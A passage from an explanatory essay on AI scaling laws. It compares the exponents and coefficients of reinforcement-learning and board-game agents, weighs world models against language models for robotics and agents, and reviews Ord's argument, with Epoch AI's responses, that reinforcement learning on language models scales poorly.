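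On the same scale, Zheng and colleagues' Elo gains correspond to exponents of 0.60 in Starpilot and 0.56 in Craftax. Their agents don't plan, yet these exponents are closer to AlphaZero's in Connect Four than AlphaZero's exponent in Hex is. This similarity may be a coincidence, because the Starpilot and Craftax ratings compare scores on the same levels instead of the results of games between opponents. But if one algorithm's exponent can more than double from one board game to another, a figure from a single game is weak evidence about a different architecture.

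### Why the coefficient often matters more

The coefficients of scaling laws differ far more than their exponents. Pearce and colleagues used the same transformer architecture and the same recordings of human play for two tasks. At 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the best model size was 27 million parameters for predicting the next frame and 2 million for predicting the player's next action. Hilton and colleagues also found similar exponents for Dota 2 and the simplest digit game, despite a 2,000-fold gap in training between them.

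To compare the practical effect of a coefficient and an exponent, suppose three agents need the following compute to reach skill level $P$:

$$C_X = 10^{18}P^{2} \qquad C_Y = 10^{21}P^{2} \qquad C_Z = 10^{18}P^{2.2}$$

Y's coefficient is 1,000 times worse than X's, and Z's exponent is 10% worse. To reach $P = 1{,}000$, X needs 10²⁴ FLOPs, Z needs 4 × 10²⁴ and Y needs 10²⁷. If training X costs \$10 million, training Z costs \$40 million and training Y costs \$10 billion. If affordable compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as Cotra's 2020 assumptions implied, Z would reach this level a year and a half after X, and Y would take seven and a half years longer than X.

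Z's worse exponent eventually makes it need more compute than Y, despite Y's worse coefficient, but only at skill levels where even X would need more than 10⁴⁸ FLOPs. A larger difference in exponent would matter at much lower skill levels. Small reported differences in exponent, many of which are within the method's uncertainty, are therefore a poor basis for choosing a design whose coefficient is unknown.

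### Would almost any architecture succeed with enough resources?

Kokotajlo guessed in 2021 that many architectures, including EfficientZero, would probably reach superintelligence with enough resources. For a particular design to do so, its network must be able to represent a good enough policy, and training must be able to find it. The agent's experience must also contain the information that the policy requires. The error that remains with unlimited model size and data, the $E$ in the loss formulas, must be low enough for the task.

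Adding resources does not always meet these conditions. Extra parameters don't give Dreamer 4 access to events before its 9.6-second window. RoboJEPA's fitted $E$ fell when its developers changed the training method. A planner that avoids actions whose values it has misestimated may never gather the experience needed to correct them. Kokotajlo's claim is easier to defend if designers may repair such faults as they scale, but then it is a weaker claim about the original architecture.

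Even if the claim is true, it doesn't help anyone choose between architectures. With unlimited memory, a table listing the best move for every possible arrangement of a 9×9 Hex board would play perfectly. But it would need up to $3^{81}$, or about 4 × 10³⁸, entries, far more than any real computer could store. Jones's largest networks had roughly 8 million weights.

When budgets are finite, a scaling law's exponent and coefficient both matter, and the best design can depend on the budget. *Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe* took agents' earlier failure to improve with size as evidence that nobody had yet found the right way to do reinforcement learning, much like language modelling before the transformer. The changes that let TD-MPC2 scale partly support this view, but they kept the basic method of planning in a learned model.

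### The dispute over language models and world models

Investors are now spending billions of dollars on alternatives to larger language models. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, believes that scaling language models will not be enough to reach human-level AI. His company, AMI Labs, is developing world models that predict abstract states instead of words or pixels, as V-JEPA 2 does. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever thinks the field has returned to an "age of research", but with bigger computers.

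People learn from much less experience than AI systems do, which is one argument for a new approach. A writer for Transformer passed a driving test after 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. At an average of 25 miles an hour, the real miles alone would take 8 million hours, 160,000 times as long as the writer's practice. But a teenager learning to drive has already spent years learning how objects and people move. The comparison also doesn't favour world models over language models, because Waymo's system isn't a language model.

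The opposing view draws on the Bitter Lesson, AI researcher Rich Sutton's argument that general methods that use a lot of computation usually beat methods that build in human ideas about thinking. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling language models will stop working soon. Language agents can complete increasingly long tasks without a separate planner, which is strong evidence that long tasks on a computer don't require a separate world model. However, the Bitter Lesson is not an argument against planning, because search is also a general way to use computation.

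For robots, the evidence is more mixed. Zholus and colleagues tested two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, on the same type of robot arm as RoboJEPA:

| Agent | Grasp | Lift and hold | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST, no planning | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅, no planning | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |

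The models without planning did better at picking and placing, the focus of the robot data used to fine-tune them. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the models failed at lifting because the word "lift" rarely appears in that data. Each approach currently does better on some tasks, but RoboJEPA was trained differently and received an image of the finished task instead of a written instruction, so the researchers treat the results as context rather than a direct comparison.

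The two approaches also overlap. Qwen-AgentWorld is both a language model and a world model, so a developer can scale both at once.

### Ord's argument about reinforcement learning

Developers have also used reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that this training scales poorly. He estimates that developers typically need 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning to match the gain from giving the model 100 times as much compute for reasoning when it is in use.

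Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) bases the estimate on a chart OpenAI published of o1's performance on a mathematics exam. A hundredfold increase in reasoning compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The same improvement therefore takes about twice as many tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute as in reasoning compute.

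Ord accepts that reinforcement learning has brought impressive gains, but says developers could afford to scale it up so much only because they started from a very low base. Once scaling it further becomes impractical, he argues, most gains from this approach will have to come from longer reasoning, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model. He expects longer reasoning to keep helping, so continued progress by language agents is consistent with his argument. The argument doesn't show that world models would do better, since many of them also rely on reinforcement learning.

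Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer reasoning useful, but considers the data thin because OpenAI's chart had few points and no numbers on its compute axis. The training algorithm also makes a large difference. In another study, at much smaller scales, a method called ScaleRL gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, a common alternative. If the same improvement applied to o1, Ord's figure of 10,000 would fall to 100.

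Longer reasoning may not stay expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% accuracy in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI warns that this trend may be exaggerated, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do unusually well on benchmarks.

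Extrapolating from a straight section of a curve is risky in any case. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that an S-shaped curve fits more reliably than a power law:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling, and $C_{mid}$ and $B$ determine how quickly the score rises. For example, with a starting score of 20%, a ceiling of 80% and $B = 1$, the score at $C_{mid}$ is 50%. Ten times as much compute raises it to about 75%, but another tenfold increase raises it only to about 79%.

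*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that an S-curve and a straight line in log compute both fit the observed training runs very well. In mathematics, forecasts from these fits were highly reliable only up to about twice the observed compute, and they varied more in coding and planning. A forecast over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, optimistic or pessimistic, goes far beyond that range.

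Ord's estimate also differs sharply from the trade-off between training and search in board games. It implies that ten times as much reinforcement learning can replace about two-thirds of a language model's reasoning compute, whereas in Hex, ten times as much training replaced fourteen-fifteenths of the search. The comparison is loose because Ord counts only the reinforcement learning that follows a language model's initial training, while Jones counts all of an agent's training. But a developer who used the Hex figure to plan a language model's compute could greatly overestimate how much reasoning extra reinforcement learning would replace.
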